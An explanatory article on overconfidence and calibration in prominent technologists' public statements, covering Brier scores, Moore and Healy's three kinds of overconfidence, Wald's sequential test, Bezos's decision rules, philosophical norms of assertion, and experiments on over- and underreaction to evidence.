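# Overconfidence and quick public judgement by prominent technologists

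## What are calibration and overconfidence, and how are they measured?

On 19 March 2020 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on Twitter that the United States would have "probably close to zero new cases" of COVID-19 by the end of April. The technology news site The Next Web later noted that the country was reporting more than 20,000 new cases a day at the end of that month.

Founders and chief executives of technology companies often make statements like this one about their own products, the future of a technology, and events outside their business. Most of the relevant research in psychology and economics is about overconfidence, which means being more certain, or thinking more highly of oneself, than the facts support. Much of it tests students on trivia questions rather than executives on product launches, but the same measures can be used for both. They require a record of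 many statements, though, and are of little use for judging a single remark. Musk wrote "probably", for example, and someone who says "probably" should be wrong fairly often.

### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the claims she makes with 80% confidence come true 80% of the time.

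An executive who makes ten forecasts, each with 90% confidence, and gets six right appears overconfident by 30 percentage points. Bad luck could explain the result, but a forecaster whose 90% claims come true nine times in ten would get six or fewer right in only about one in eighty such sets. That figure assumes that the forecasts are independent. If all ten depend on the same thing, such as whether one chip ships on time, the four failures are closer to one failure, and the sample is effectively much smaller than ten.

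The Brier score summarizes a record like this in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, each of the executive's six hits adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of her four misses adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for a total of 3.30, or 0.33 per forecast. If she had stated 60% confidence in the same ten forecasts, each hit would have added 0.16 and each miss 0.36, for a total of 2.40, or 0.24 per forecast. Her score would have improved without her knowing any more about the world. Even saying 50% every time, which claims no knowledge either way, would have scored 0.25, better than her score at 90%.

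Because the errors are squared, a forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance gets the lowest expected score by saying 60%. Exaggerating to 90% adds 0.09 to the expected score, the same as the gap between the two results above.

Saying 60% about everything is still not much use, even when it is well calibrated. *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, an analysis by Greenberg and Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, gives the example of someone who flips a coin to answer each yes-or-no question, claims 50% confidence every time, and comes out perfectly calibrated. The coin-flipper lacks resolution, the ability to separate the things that happen from the things that do not. Suppose the executive had said 80% for five of her events, of which four happened, and 40% for the other five, of which two happened. Six of the ten events still happen and her calibration is still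 perfect, but her Brier score drops to 0.20 because she has sorted the likelier events from the less likely. The score also depends on how predictable the events were, so comparing two people who forecast different things is risky.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Researchers have used "overconfidence" to mean at least three things, which Moore and Healy (2008) distinguished in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. Overestimation is thinking that one's performance or chance of success is better than it is, as when a student believes she got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is overrating oneself relative to others, as when she believes she got the top score but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure of one's answer, whether that answer is too high or too low. A student who is 95% sure she scored below five but scored seven is overprecise, even though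 she underestimated her score.

By Moore and Healy's count, roughly 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence had examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement, and researchers routinely assumed that all three had the same psychological cause. To test this assumption, Moore and Healy gave 82 students eighteen ten-question quizzes, ranging from easy to very hard, and paid them for accurate guesses about their own scores and the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant. The payments followed a quadratic rule, related to the Brier score, under which honest guesses paid best. On the hard quizzes, the students overestimated their own scores, guessing an average of 1.50 correct answers when they had 0.71, but they also placed themselves too low relative to the other person, by 1.36 points. On the easy quizzes, they slightly underestimated their own scores and placed themselves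 too high, by about half a point. Across the eighteen quizzes, those that produced more overestimation tended to produce less overplacement, with a correlation of −0.64.

Moore and Healy's explanation does not depend on vanity. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they hedge towards what they expected beforehand, and they hedge more when guessing about others. Suppose a student expects everyone to score five on a quiz, but it is hard and she feels she got one. She guesses two for herself and, because she knows less about the others, three for them. If everybody in fact scored one, she has overestimated her own score but still thinks she is below average. If the quiz is easy and everybody scores nine, the same hedging leads her to guess eight for herself and seven for the others, so she underestimates her own score but thinks she is above average,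 which is overplacement.

One person can therefore make opposite errors at once. A founder building something nobody has built before may well overestimate the odds of finishing on time while underrating the company against its rivals. The same founder running a familiar business might do the reverse. Evidence of one form of overconfidence does not establish the others.

Overprecision behaved differently from the other two forms of overconfidence. The students were about 90% confident in ranges that contained the true score only 73% of the time, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy on easy, medium and hard quizzes. Moore and Healy acknowledge that their theory does not explain this.

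### Ranges and stated probabilities

Researchers have two usual ways of testing calibration. In the interval test, the experimenter asks for a range rather than a single answer: how long is the Nile, with a low and a high figure such that the respondent is 90% sure the truth lies between them? After enough questions the experimenter counts how many ranges contain the truth. For a calibrated person the count is nine in ten. Studies typically find half or fewer. (Researchers have put the same kind of question to finance executives about the stock market.)

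Working in a field does not seem to reduce overconfidence much. *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, by McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, asked information-technology professionals and university students for 90% ranges about the IT industry and about the students' own university. Experts centred their ranges closer to the truth, which should have raised their hit rate, but they also made the ranges narrower, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident.

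In the probability test, the respondent picks an answer and says how likely it is to be right. For example, the respondent might choose whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, then give a confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%. The experimenter groups the answers by confidence and checks what share of each group was correct. The format is close to an ordinary forecast, but Moore and Healy point out that with one question and two options, being too sure of the answer is the same as overrating one's performance, so the experimenter cannot tell overprecision from overestimation.

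The two tests also give different results. *Overconfidence* (Klayman, Soll and colleagues, 1999) found little general overconfidence on two-choice questions but a great deal in ranges. Part of the reason may be that people do not take "90%" literally when they give a range. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, Teigen and Jørgensen asked people for ranges at a set level of confidence, such as 90%, and then asked how often those ranges would capture the truth. The answers were far lower, around 50% for instance. A very wide range is useless in conversation, so perhaps people give the range they would offer a colleague.

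That cannot be the whole explanation, because overprecision also appears in an easier format. In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) had people assign probabilities to ready-made brackets, for example for the commuting time of a random full-time worker in Philadelphia. Participants had a fair idea of how much commuting times vary, but they did not spread their probabilities further to allow for being wrong about Philadelphia. They knew that their knowledge was patchy but did not know how to widen their estimates to reflect this.

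### Scoring a statement that carries no number

Executives rarely attach a probability to their public statements, and even more rarely give a 90% range. Scoring their calibration therefore requires inferring a probability or range from what they said, and the score depends on how that is done.

A claim needs a deadline before it can be scored. Without one, as Greenberg and Travis M. observe, a prediction can come true but can never be false, only "not true yet", so counting such claims inflates the forecaster's accuracy. Musk's 2014 statement that a Tesla would drive itself from highway on-ramp to exit "in less than a year" has a clear deadline. Sometimes the scorer has to infer the date from a phrase like "not for much longer", which is a judgement call. Greenberg and Travis M. also excluded predictions that almost anyone would make and those that Musk could bring about just by deciding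 to.

It also has to be clear what counts as a correct prediction, preferably before anyone checks the outcome. The blogger Dan Luu quotes an often-repeated claim that the futurist Ray Kurzweil has been right 86% of the time. Of 147 predictions, 115 were counted as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Without those 12, the figure is 78%. If a forecast predicts only a date, being two years off is a miss, and a scorer who counts it as correct should at least say so.

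The scorer then has to assume a level of confidence. Greenberg and Travis M. reason that anyone who says publicly and without qualification that something will happen must think it more likely than not, or the statement is misleading. For Musk they had firmer evidence, since he has written that he aims for dates with even odds of being early or late. The assumption can change the result a good deal. A forecaster with a 40% hit rate is overconfident by 10 points if the scorer assumes 50% confidence and by 50 points if the scorer assumes 90%. It is safest to assume the lowest confidence that the words allow and check whether the hit rate still falls below it.

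Finally, the sample must not consist of predictions chosen because they failed. Gizmodo has published a collection of Musk's promises and predictions that did not come true. Even if every entry is accurate, the collection cannot be used to measure calibration, because its hit rate is zero by construction. The COVID tweet comes from a similar list, so it is used here only as an illustration. Greenberg and Travis M. searched Musk's posts for words such as "predict" and "will", and added web searches and an AI research tool with instructions not to favour hits or misses. They concede that his errors may still be easier to find because journalists may report them more eagerly than his successes, and no search can fully correct for that.

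### The hard-easy effect and regression to the mean

Some researchers think that much of the apparent overconfidence in studies results from how the data were collected and analysed. People look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. On two-choice questions, the switch comes at about 75% correct. An experimenter can therefore produce either result by changing the difficulty of the questions, so they argue that it is unclear whether either result reflects a general human tendency.

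Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that the hard–easy effect results largely from the arithmetic of scoring. On a scale from 50% to 100%, a person who gets everything right cannot score as overconfident, and a person who does no better than chance cannot score as underconfident. Also, because the overconfidence score is average confidence minus the proportion correct, bad luck that lowers the proportion correct raises the score by the same amount. When Juslin and colleagues corrected data from their own laboratory for both problems, the slope linking difficulty to overconfidence shrank from −0.63 to −0.20, and the margin of error around the corrected slope included zero.

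They also suspected that the choice of questions exaggerated overconfidence. Quiz writers like surprising facts, which are those on which sensible reasoning gives the wrong answer. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of results from questions that researchers had selected in the usual way with 35 sets from questions drawn at random from a defined class, such as all the countries of the world. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but people got 64% of the selected questions right and 72% of the random ones. Overconfidence was therefore nine percentage points on the selected questions and one point on the random ones. A list of famous bad calls by technologists is a selected set of the same kind.

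Regression to the mean can also make an unbiased forecaster look overconfident. Stated confidence is noisy, so the claims that someone marks at 95% include some that a passing mood pushed up from 85%. As a group, those claims will come true less than 95% of the time even if the person has no bias, and for the same reason the claims marked at 55% will come true more than 55% of the time. Anyone who looks only at a forecaster's boldest statements will therefore find overconfidence almost automatically. Comparing average confidence with average accuracy across all forecasts is much less affected by this problem.

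The finding of overprecision in ranges holds up reasonably well against both objections. Klayman and colleagues designed their experiments to separate real bias from apparent bias produced by statistical effects, and they still found pronounced overconfidence in ranges, which varied with the subject of the questions but not with their difficulty. The general claim that people are overconfident on two-choice questions holds up poorly.

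### Can apparent overconfidence be rational?

The best-known finding about overplacement is that most people rate themselves above average. In a much-cited survey by Ola Svenson, 77% of Swedish respondents thought they drove more safely than the median driver. Benoît and Dubra (2011) showed in *Apparent Overconfidence* that such a result is not proof of error, even though only half of any group can be in the top half.

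The working version of their paper, *Overconfidence?* (2007), gives a simple example. A third of drivers are good and never have accidents, a third are middling and have one in a given period with probability 2/5, and a third are bad and have one with probability 4/5. At first, nobody knows which kind of driver he is. After one period, 60% of drivers have had no accident. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, each of them should now put 5/9 on being a good driver, 1/3 on middling and 1/9 on bad. So 60% of drivers rate themselves above average, and all of them have reasoned correctly from what they knew. The other 40% rate themselves below average, and the beliefs of the whole population average out to the true share of each kind of driver.

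Benoît and Dubra do not claim that people are free of overconfidence, only that this sort of data cannot show it. *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2013) gives a condition for data that can. Suppose that a fraction x of a group believe, each with probability at least q, that they are in the top y of the group, where y is smaller than q. Rational people could hold those beliefs only if q times x is no greater than y. Svenson also found that 82.5% of his American respondents placed themselves in the top 30% for driving skill. If each of them meant "more likely than not", then q times x is 0.5 × 0.825, or about 0.41, which is more than 0.30, so at least some of them were mistaken. The survey answers don't show whether they meant that, so Benoît and colleagues had people choose between a bet on their own quiz score and a bet on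 drawing a coloured chip from a bag, because the choice reveals how likely they think they are to win the quiz bet. Both of their experiments, on easy quizzes, found real overplacement, though not on every test they ran. They note that Moore and Healy's data show no such bias by the same standard.

Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2023), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied about 230 store managers who competed for bonuses every quarter and saw their rankings each time. They used past rankings to compare each manager's prediction with what that manager's record justified, not just with the actual result. Measured against their records, 48% of the managers were overconfident and 21% underconfident. Long-serving managers were about as overconfident as the rest, which is hard to explain if they were reasoning well from private information, since years of results should have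 corrected their overconfidence.

Ranges and stated probabilities are more reliable tests of overconfidence than better-than-average surveys. People who start from accurate expectations and revise them correctly should find, over a large and fairly chosen set of questions, that their 90% ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time. But the philosopher Kevin Dorst asks, in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023), when researchers can infer irrational overconfidence just from finding that, for example, only 60% of someone's 80% opinions are true. A reasonable person can be unlucky in the evidence or the questions they get. This matters more for judging a speaker's reasoning than for using their forecasts. If a fair sample of an executive's 80% claims has come true 60% of the time, a listener with nothing else to go on should treat the next one as a 60% claim, however sensibly the executive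 arrived at it.

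## When is it reasonable to conclude before all the facts are in?

It can be reasonable to conclude early, because the facts are hardly ever all in and collecting more of them takes time or money. Everyone who makes decisions does so without certainty, and it is possible to stop collecting facts too late as well as too soon. The mathematics of deciding when to stop dates from the Second World War. Coleman recounts in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* that Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, then analysts with the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, ran into a problem that led the mathematician Abraham Wald to develop sequential analysis. In this method, the investigator examines evidence as it arrives instead of fixing the amount in advance.

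### Wald's sequential test

Suppose an executive wants to know whether a service outage began in her own company's software or at a supplier. Reports reach her one at a time, each identifying one or the other as the source. The reports are independent, and each is right 60% of the time.

She starts with the prior odds, which are the odds before any reports arrive. If past outages have split equally between the two causes, these are 1 to 1. She then adjusts the odds using each report's likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the report is if its claim is true than if it is false. Here that is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Each report blaming the software multiplies the odds on software by 1.5, and each report blaming the supplier divides them by 1.5. Two conflicting reports cancel out, so the reports' combined effect depends only on how many more one side has than the other. She stops when the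 odds reach a threshold in either direction.

If she stops after one report, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and she has a 60% chance of being right. If she waits until one side leads by four reports, the odds are 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, and she has an 84% chance. A lead of eight gives odds of about 26 to 1, or a 96% chance.

The extra accuracy takes nearly three times as many reports. Each report moves the lead towards the truth with probability 0.6 and away from it with probability 0.4, for an average gain of 0.2. With a threshold of four, she finishes four ahead on the right side about 83.5% of the time and on the wrong side the other 16.5%, so her average final lead towards the truth is 4 × (0.835 − 0.165), or 2.68. At 0.2 per report, that takes about 13 reports. With a threshold of eight, the same calculation gives about 37.

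This is still quicker than fixing the number of reports in advance and going with the majority, which would take 23 reports to reach 84%. TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* gives the general result that, among tests with the same error rates, Wald's needs the fewest observations on average.

The number of reports needed varies a lot around that average. About 16% of the time, the first four all agree and the executive can stop there. Her conclusion is then just as reliable as if she had reached the same lead after forty reports. An observer therefore couldn't tell from her speed alone whether she had been careless.

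The prior odds matter as much as the reports. If suppliers cause only one outage in ten, the odds that the supplier is at fault start at 1 to 9, and a lead of four reports pointing to the supplier raises the probability to only 36%. She would need a lead of ten to pass 84%. The reports also need to be independent. If four reports repeat one engineer's guess, they count as one, and her accuracy is 60% rather than 84%. The calculation also assumes she knows how reliable the reports are, and people often misread weak signals.

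### The value of more information and the cost of delay

The right threshold depends on how much harm errors and delays do. Suppose each report takes a day to arrive and the harm from a wrong conclusion is also measured in days. The table shows the average delay plus the expected harm from error for several stopping points.

| Stop at a lead of | Chance of being right | Average number of reports | Total cost if an error costs 20 days | If it costs 100 days | If it costs 400 days |
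|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 | 9 | 41 | 161 |
| 2 | 69% | 4 | 10 | 35 | 127 |
| 4 | 84% | 13 | 17 | 30 | 79 |
| 6 | 92% | 25 | 27 | 33 | 57 |
| 8 | 96% | 37 | 38 | 41 | 52 |

If the executive loses 100 days when she is wrong, a lead of four is best. Stopping at the first report is about as bad as waiting for a lead of eight, which takes more time than it saves by preventing errors. If an error loses her 400 days, a lead of eight is best. If it loses her only 20, she should act on the first report, even though she will be wrong 40% of the time.

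In decision theory, the value of information is how much learning something is expected to improve a decision. It depends on whether the information could change what one does. Before any reports arrive, the executive can only guess, and one report raises her chance of being right from 50% to 60%. If an error would set her back 100 days, waiting for that report takes one day and saves ten on average. Once one side leads by four reports, the next one cannot change her decision. Five more could, but only if all five contradicted her current view, which has about a 2% chance of happening. Even then, she would only switch from an option with a 40% chance of being right to one with a 60% chance. Waiting for all five would therefore save her less than half a day on average.

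In this example, extra reports never make her less accurate, but real people do not always use information so well. Katsikopoulos (2010), in *The less-is-more effect*, considers people judging which of two cities is larger. If they recognize only one, they pick it and are right 80% of the time. If they recognize both, they rely on other knowledge and are right 60% of the time. Someone who recognizes 50 of 100 cities will then get 68% of the comparisons right, while someone who recognizes all 100 will get 60%. Katsikopoulos's simulations suggest that such effects could occur under many conditions but would average only one or two percentage points. They are therefore a weak reason to stop early, and avoiding delay is usually a much better one.

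### Reversible decisions and the 70% rule

The harm from an error depends largely on whether one can undo it. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, made this point to shareholders in a passage that Pollock reproduces in *Jeff Bezos on Fast, High Quality Decision-Making*. Bezos called irreversible decisions "one-way doors" and said leaders should make them slowly, after consulting widely. Most decisions, he wrote, are reversible "two-way doors", and large organizations go wrong by using the same slow process for both.

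In the following year's Amazon letter, *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, Bezos added that, as a rule of thumb, people should make most decisions with "somewhere around 70% of the information you wish you had", and that those who wait for 90% are usually being slow.

An executive with 70% of the information can be much more than 70% sure. Suppose she would ideally like a lead of eight, which takes 37 reports on average. 70% of that is about 26 reports, roughly what a lead of six requires. A lead of six makes her right 92% of the time instead of 96%, so she loses only four percentage points of accuracy by skipping nearly a third of the reports, because the last reports add the least. Bezos did not derive his figure from anything like this, and the right fraction would vary with how much harm a delay or a mistake would do. The calculation also doesn't show whether companies that decide faster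 do better, which is an empirical question.

Bezos also said that people who decide this way have to be good at recognizing and correcting bad decisions quickly, a condition that is easy to forget when repeating the rule. If they aren't, being able to reverse a decision is of little use.

Evidence that arrives after an irreversible decision cannot change it. A company that has closed a factory and sold the machines cannot respond if demand recovers next month, as it could have if it had postponed the closure. Before such a decision, even someone who seems to know the answer may have reason to check. Gerken and Petersen, in *Epistemic norms of assertion and action*, discuss an example by the philosopher Jessica Brown in which a surgeon looks at a patient's records before removing a kidney. A student is puzzled, since the surgeon surely knows which kidney to remove. The surgeon does know, but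 checking takes only a moment and removing the wrong kidney would be a disaster.

### Believing, acting and asserting

So far, "concluding" has covered three different things: acting on a claim, believing it, and telling others it is true. A manager who signs with a supplier because it will probably deliver on time has acted on a guess. She need not believe outright that it will deliver, and she has not told anyone that it will. In the Amazon letter, Bezos describes doubting that a proposed Amazon Studios show would be interesting enough and telling the team so. When they still wanted to make it, he replied at once that he would "disagree and commit", backing the show without believing in it or pretending to.

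The philosopher Jane Friedman, in *Inquiry and Belief* (2019), argues that believing an answer means treating the question as settled. In her example, the fictional detective Inspector Morse wakes with false memories of committing the murder he is about to investigate. He interviews witnesses and searches the scene as usual to avoid suspicion, but he is not trying to find out who did it, because he thinks he already knows. Friedman concludes that people ought not to believe a complete answer to a question while they are still inquiring into it. She allows for double-checking, but says a fully rational person suspends the belief first. She argues that degrees of confidence do not settle questions in this way, so someone can be 84% sure of an answer and still be trying to find out.

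The alternative to belief or disbelief is to suspend judgement. In *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017), Friedman argues that this takes more than having no opinion, since a rock has no opinion but does not suspend judgement. On her view, someone who suspends judgement treats the question as open and is sensitive to information that might answer it. She finds a similar idea in the ancient writer Sextus Empiricus, who distinguished the sceptics from other philosophers by saying that they were "still investigating". Matthew McGrath objects that a person might suspend judgement but stop inquiring, for example because better evidence will not be available until next year. Friedman replies in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude* (2024) that suspending judgement resembles being curious, which does not require constantly looking for an answer.

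Philosophers dispute the rule against believing an answer while still inquiring into the question. *Belief and Settledness* argues that the rule is implausible for standing beliefs, which people hold even when not thinking about them, and is not really a norm for beliefs presently in mind. But treating a question as closed carries a practical risk. In *Knowledge, inquiry and dogmatism*, Brown observes that the popular idea that inquiry aims at knowledge seems to imply that people who know an answer should decline further evidence, since it might mislead them. An executive who followed that advice when she only thought she knew the answer would decline evidence that could correct her.

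This matters for the 70% rule, which works only if someone is still watching for signs of error. It is therefore better to suspend judgement when acting early than to form a belief. The manager can sign the contract today and keep asking whether the supplier will deliver.

### How much must a speaker know?

To assert something is to present it to others as true. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that people must assert only what they know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* sets out the evidence for his view, much of it from ordinary conversation. "How do you know?" is a fair response to almost any assertion, even if the speaker never mentioned knowing. A speaker who admits to not knowing, or who retreats to "probably", has replaced the original claim with a weaker one. The sentence "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although it could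 be true.

Lotteries illustrate the difference between acting on a high probability and asserting that something is true. If one ticket in a million wins, a ticket holder would be foolish to spend the prize before the draw. Yet many people find it improper to tell her flatly that her ticket has lost before anyone has announced the result. Williamson argues that this is because the speaker does not know that it has lost, however probable that is. If so, even a 96% probability, based on a lead of eight reports, does not entitle the executive to announce that the supplier caused the outage, though she can say that it very probably did.

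Many philosophers think this standard is too strict. Jennifer Lackey requires only that the claim be reasonable to believe, and Igor Douven that it be rationally credible. Sanford Goldberg lets the standard vary with what speaker and audience can reasonably expect of each other. Matthew Weiner argues that an assertion needs only to be true, because people often properly make predictions without knowing that they will come true. His objection matters for technologists, since many of their boldest claims are about the future. Defenders of the knowledge norm can answer that predicting is a different act from asserting and has its own standard. John Turri ranks conjectures, assertions and guarantees by how much credibility each requires (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Which Kind of Norm?*). More recently, *Knowledge-First Epistemology* (Simion, 2025) defends an account of both assertion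 and action based on knowledge.

The choice between these theories often makes little difference to a listener. Under almost any of them, a founder with one 60% report can say "my guess is that the supplier caused it". "The supplier caused it" is much harder to defend, and leaving out "my guess is that" doesn't make the statement more accurate.

### Does a reason to act early justify an announcement?

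Some philosophers think that acting and asserting require equally good grounds. John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley imagine Hannah leading Sarah down the wrong street on a hunch that a restaurant is there. Sarah complains that Hannah shouldn't have gone that way, since she didn't know. Hawthorne and Stanley point out that this complaint sounds natural, and take that as evidence that people should treat something as a reason for acting only if they know it. Gerken and Petersen report that critics think the complaint makes equally good sense if Hannah merely lacked adequate grounds. Martin Montminy argues instead for a shared standard because an assertion should express the speaker's belief, and people also rely on their beliefs when deciding what to do.

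Gerken (2013), in *Same, same but different*, offers two cases against holding actions and assertions to the same standard. In the first, an employee has strong evidence, though perhaps not enough for a conviction, that his boss, Ortcutt, is spying for a competitor. If he accuses Ortcutt at a board meeting, company rules will trigger a formal process before anyone can collect more evidence. He can reasonably set a trap for Ortcutt, but he should not yet announce his suspicion.

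In the second case, the captain of a quiz team recalls that the capital of Trinidad and Tobago is Port of Spain. The answer is worth a million dollars, which would pay for a necessary operation, and the team has two minutes to confer. She can tell her teammates the answer straight away, but it would be irresponsible to press the button before checking with them.

Gerken concedes that such cases are inconclusive, and a defender of the shared standard could say that the stakes differ, not the standard. But the difference in stakes is what matters to someone deciding whether to speak. In Wald's terms, acting and announcing each have their own losses from error and delay, and so their own thresholds for evidence. The manager who has to choose a supplier by Friday has a reason to choose on incomplete evidence, but she has no deadline for telling the public which supplier is best. If she names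 one anyway and is wrong, people who relied on her may lose money, and she may find it harder to change her own mind. The urgency of the decision is not a reason to announce early unless delaying the announcement would also do harm.

Speaking early is easy to justify in the quiz case because the captain's teammates know the subject, can correct her before anything happens, and benefit from hearing her view while there is still time. Much the same is true when an executive thinks aloud among her engineers. Speaking early is usually harder to justify when she addresses millions of strangers, because few of them can check the claim and many may act on it before a correction reaches them.

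### Warnings

The case for speaking publicly before the facts are in is strongest when delay would make a warning less useful. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that a batch of cars has faulty brakes. A false alarm would leave each owner without a car for a day, while driving with faulty brakes would do harm equivalent to fifty such days, which a warning today would prevent. A test could settle the matter by tomorrow, but half the harm would occur before then. Waiting would therefore allow an average of five days' harm per owner (20% of 25) to avoid at most 0.8 days' inconvenience (80% of 1). The engineer should issue the warning today, even though the brakes are probably fine.

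She should not say that the brakes are faulty, though, because that has an 80% chance of being false. Calling the statement a warning does not obviously lower the standard for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neri Marsili argues that a norm that applies to "I ate all your biscuits" also applies to "I warn you that I ate all your biscuits". The engineer can instead say that the brakes may be faulty and that owners should not drive until the company has tested them. What she knows supports both statements. The second fits a proposal by Ishani Maitra and Brian Weatherson, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that if someone should do a thing, they are in a position to say that they should do it.

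Occasionally there is no time to check the facts, and someone has to shout "It's going to explode!" with only a bad smell as evidence. Kvanvig notes in *Norms of Assertion* that all sides in the debate accept breaking a norm of assertion in cases like this, when a life is at stake.

The argument does not extend to every early statement on an urgent subject. Elon Musk's forecast of close to zero new COVID-19 cases was a reassurance. People who believe a false reassurance may drop precautions they need, rather than take unnecessary ones as they would after a false warning. Musk did say "probably", which makes the statement easier to defend as an assertion, but a listener deciding whether to relax would still have needed to know how likely he thought it was.

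## What goes wrong when people judge from little evidence?

In practice, the executive dealing with the service outage would have to guess how reliable each report was. People tend to give weak evidence too much weight and strong evidence too little, and they are slow to notice when facts are missing. Waiting for more facts does not reliably solve either problem, because people's confidence often grows faster than their accuracy.

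### Weak signals and strong signals

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, recruited 500 people online for a card game with two decks. One deck had more spades than diamonds, and the other usually had the same proportions reversed. A computer chose a deck at random and drew one card from it, and participants stated the probability that the card came from each deck. If 55% of the first deck is spades and 55% of the second is diamonds, a spade has a 55% chance of having come from the first deck.

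Over twelve rounds, the researchers varied the proportions to produce 16 signal strengths. The weakest cards pointed to the right deck 50.5% of the time and the strongest about 95%, a percentage known as the signal's diagnosticity. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, so participants could not easily work out the proportions in their heads. Accurate answers improved their chance of a $100 bonus, though only five of the 500 were considered for one.

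Almost everyone changed their answers in the right direction, and by more when the card was stronger, but the changes did not vary enough with the card's strength. On average, people overreacted to cards with a diagnosticity below about 64% and underreacted to cards above it. Earlier experiments had mostly found underreaction, probably because they used stronger signals. None of the 21 papers in one survey tested a single signal of this kind with a diagnosticity below 60%.

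The researchers measured a signal's strength, S, as the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio. For a 55% card the ratio is 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, and S is 0.20. On average, participants behaved as if the strength were k × S^β, with k = 0.88 and β = 0.76. Because β is below 1, doubling the true strength multiplies the perceived strength by only about 1.7. The table shows what the formula implies for several cards.

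| How often the card points to the right deck | Answer implied by the formula | Weight on the signal (1 = correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 51.1% | 2.25 |
| 55% | 56.5% | 1.29 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 75.5% | 0.81 |
| 95% | 88% | 0.68 |

People therefore treat the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they are, but the resulting error is only about half a percentage point. This bias alone cannot make anyone nearly certain from one rumour. It could matter more when weak signals accumulate. Suppose an executive follows a story through many small, independent news items, each with a diagnosticity of 52.5%, and the items favouring one side outnumber those favouring the other by ten. She should be 73% sure, but if she inflates each item as the formula predicts, she will be 82% sure. She might not inflate them all, however, since participants who saw three cards at once reacted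 less than they did to one card of the same total strength.

Augenblick and colleagues think this happens because people usually know whether a piece of news should raise or lower their estimate, but only roughly by how much. For example, people know that praise from a manager raises their chance of promotion, but not by how much. They therefore lean towards a middling estimate of the news's strength, which is too high for weak news and too low for strong news. It fits this explanation that the distortion was larger among people whose answers were more erratic, and that it shrank with practice.

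People may also seek too much weak evidence and too little strong evidence. In an experiment described in a 2023 draft of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy up to three cards before guessing. Most bought at least one card when its diagnosticity was 55% or lower, although it cost more than it was worth. When diagnosticity was 73% and buying three was best, 81% bought fewer. Curiosity may explain some purchases of weak cards, but not why participants bought too few strong ones.

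### Basketball, betting and forecasts

Because a card game is an artificial test of judgement, Augenblick and colleagues also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after a player made or missed a shot. A shot in the first quarter is weak evidence about the final result, and a shot late in the fourth quarter is much stronger evidence. Compared with a calculator that uses the results of past games, the fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the correct weight and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of it.

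Betting markets provide a test with real money. Nobody knows the correct probability at each moment of a game, but people who reason correctly change their minds only when they learn something, so over many cases the size of the changes should match the fall in their uncertainty. The researchers measured the changes by adding up the squared movements in the probability p, and measured uncertainty as p(1 − p). If the betting price on a team rises from 50% to 53% and falls back, the changes add up to 0.03² + 0.03² = 0.0018, while uncertainty has not fallen at all. This can happen now and then without any error, but if it keeps happening, bettors are reacting to noise.

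They applied the test to about 260,000 sporting events on the Betfair exchange and to options on the S&P 500 share index from 1996 to 2018. In all five sports, prices moved too much early in the game and mostly too little later. Option prices moved too much until about ten trading days before the options expired. Months before expiry, a day's news barely reduced uncertainty, yet prices kept moving. Other errors, such as neglecting base rates, can also produce excess movement, so the market data support the card experiments but could not establish the cause on their own.

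A founder predicting where a technology will be in five years is in much the same position as an options trader months before expiry. This week's demonstration or product delay is usually weak evidence about where the technology will be by then, and the market results suggest that even people with money at stake overreact to such evidence.

Whether people react too little or too much to evidence also depends on the kind of question. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024) found that people underreacted to signals when judging an underlying state of affairs but overreacted when revising forecasts. An executive might be too slow to conclude that a rival's product is good and too quick to change her prediction of its sales. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) attributes such errors to limits on attention and mental processing.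 Its model predicts overreaction when the situation is complex and the signals are noisy, as they often are in the first hours of a news story.

### Striking evidence and reliable evidence

The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky distinguished the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it looks, from its weight, meaning how far one can rely on it. In a letter of recommendation, strength is the warmth of the praise and weight is the credibility of the writer. "Strength" here does not mean the likelihood ratio. In experiments published in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992) and summarized in Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), they found that people pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight. This makes people overconfident when evidence is striking but thin, and underconfident when it is plentiful but undramatic.

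Suppose four of the first five outage reports, each right 60% of the time, blame the software. That is a lead of three, which makes the software 77% likely to be at fault. If 23 of 40 reports blame it, the split looks much less impressive, but the lead is six and the probability is 92%. In Griffin and Tversky's experiments with random samples, people overestimated the probability in cases like the first and underestimated it in cases like the second.

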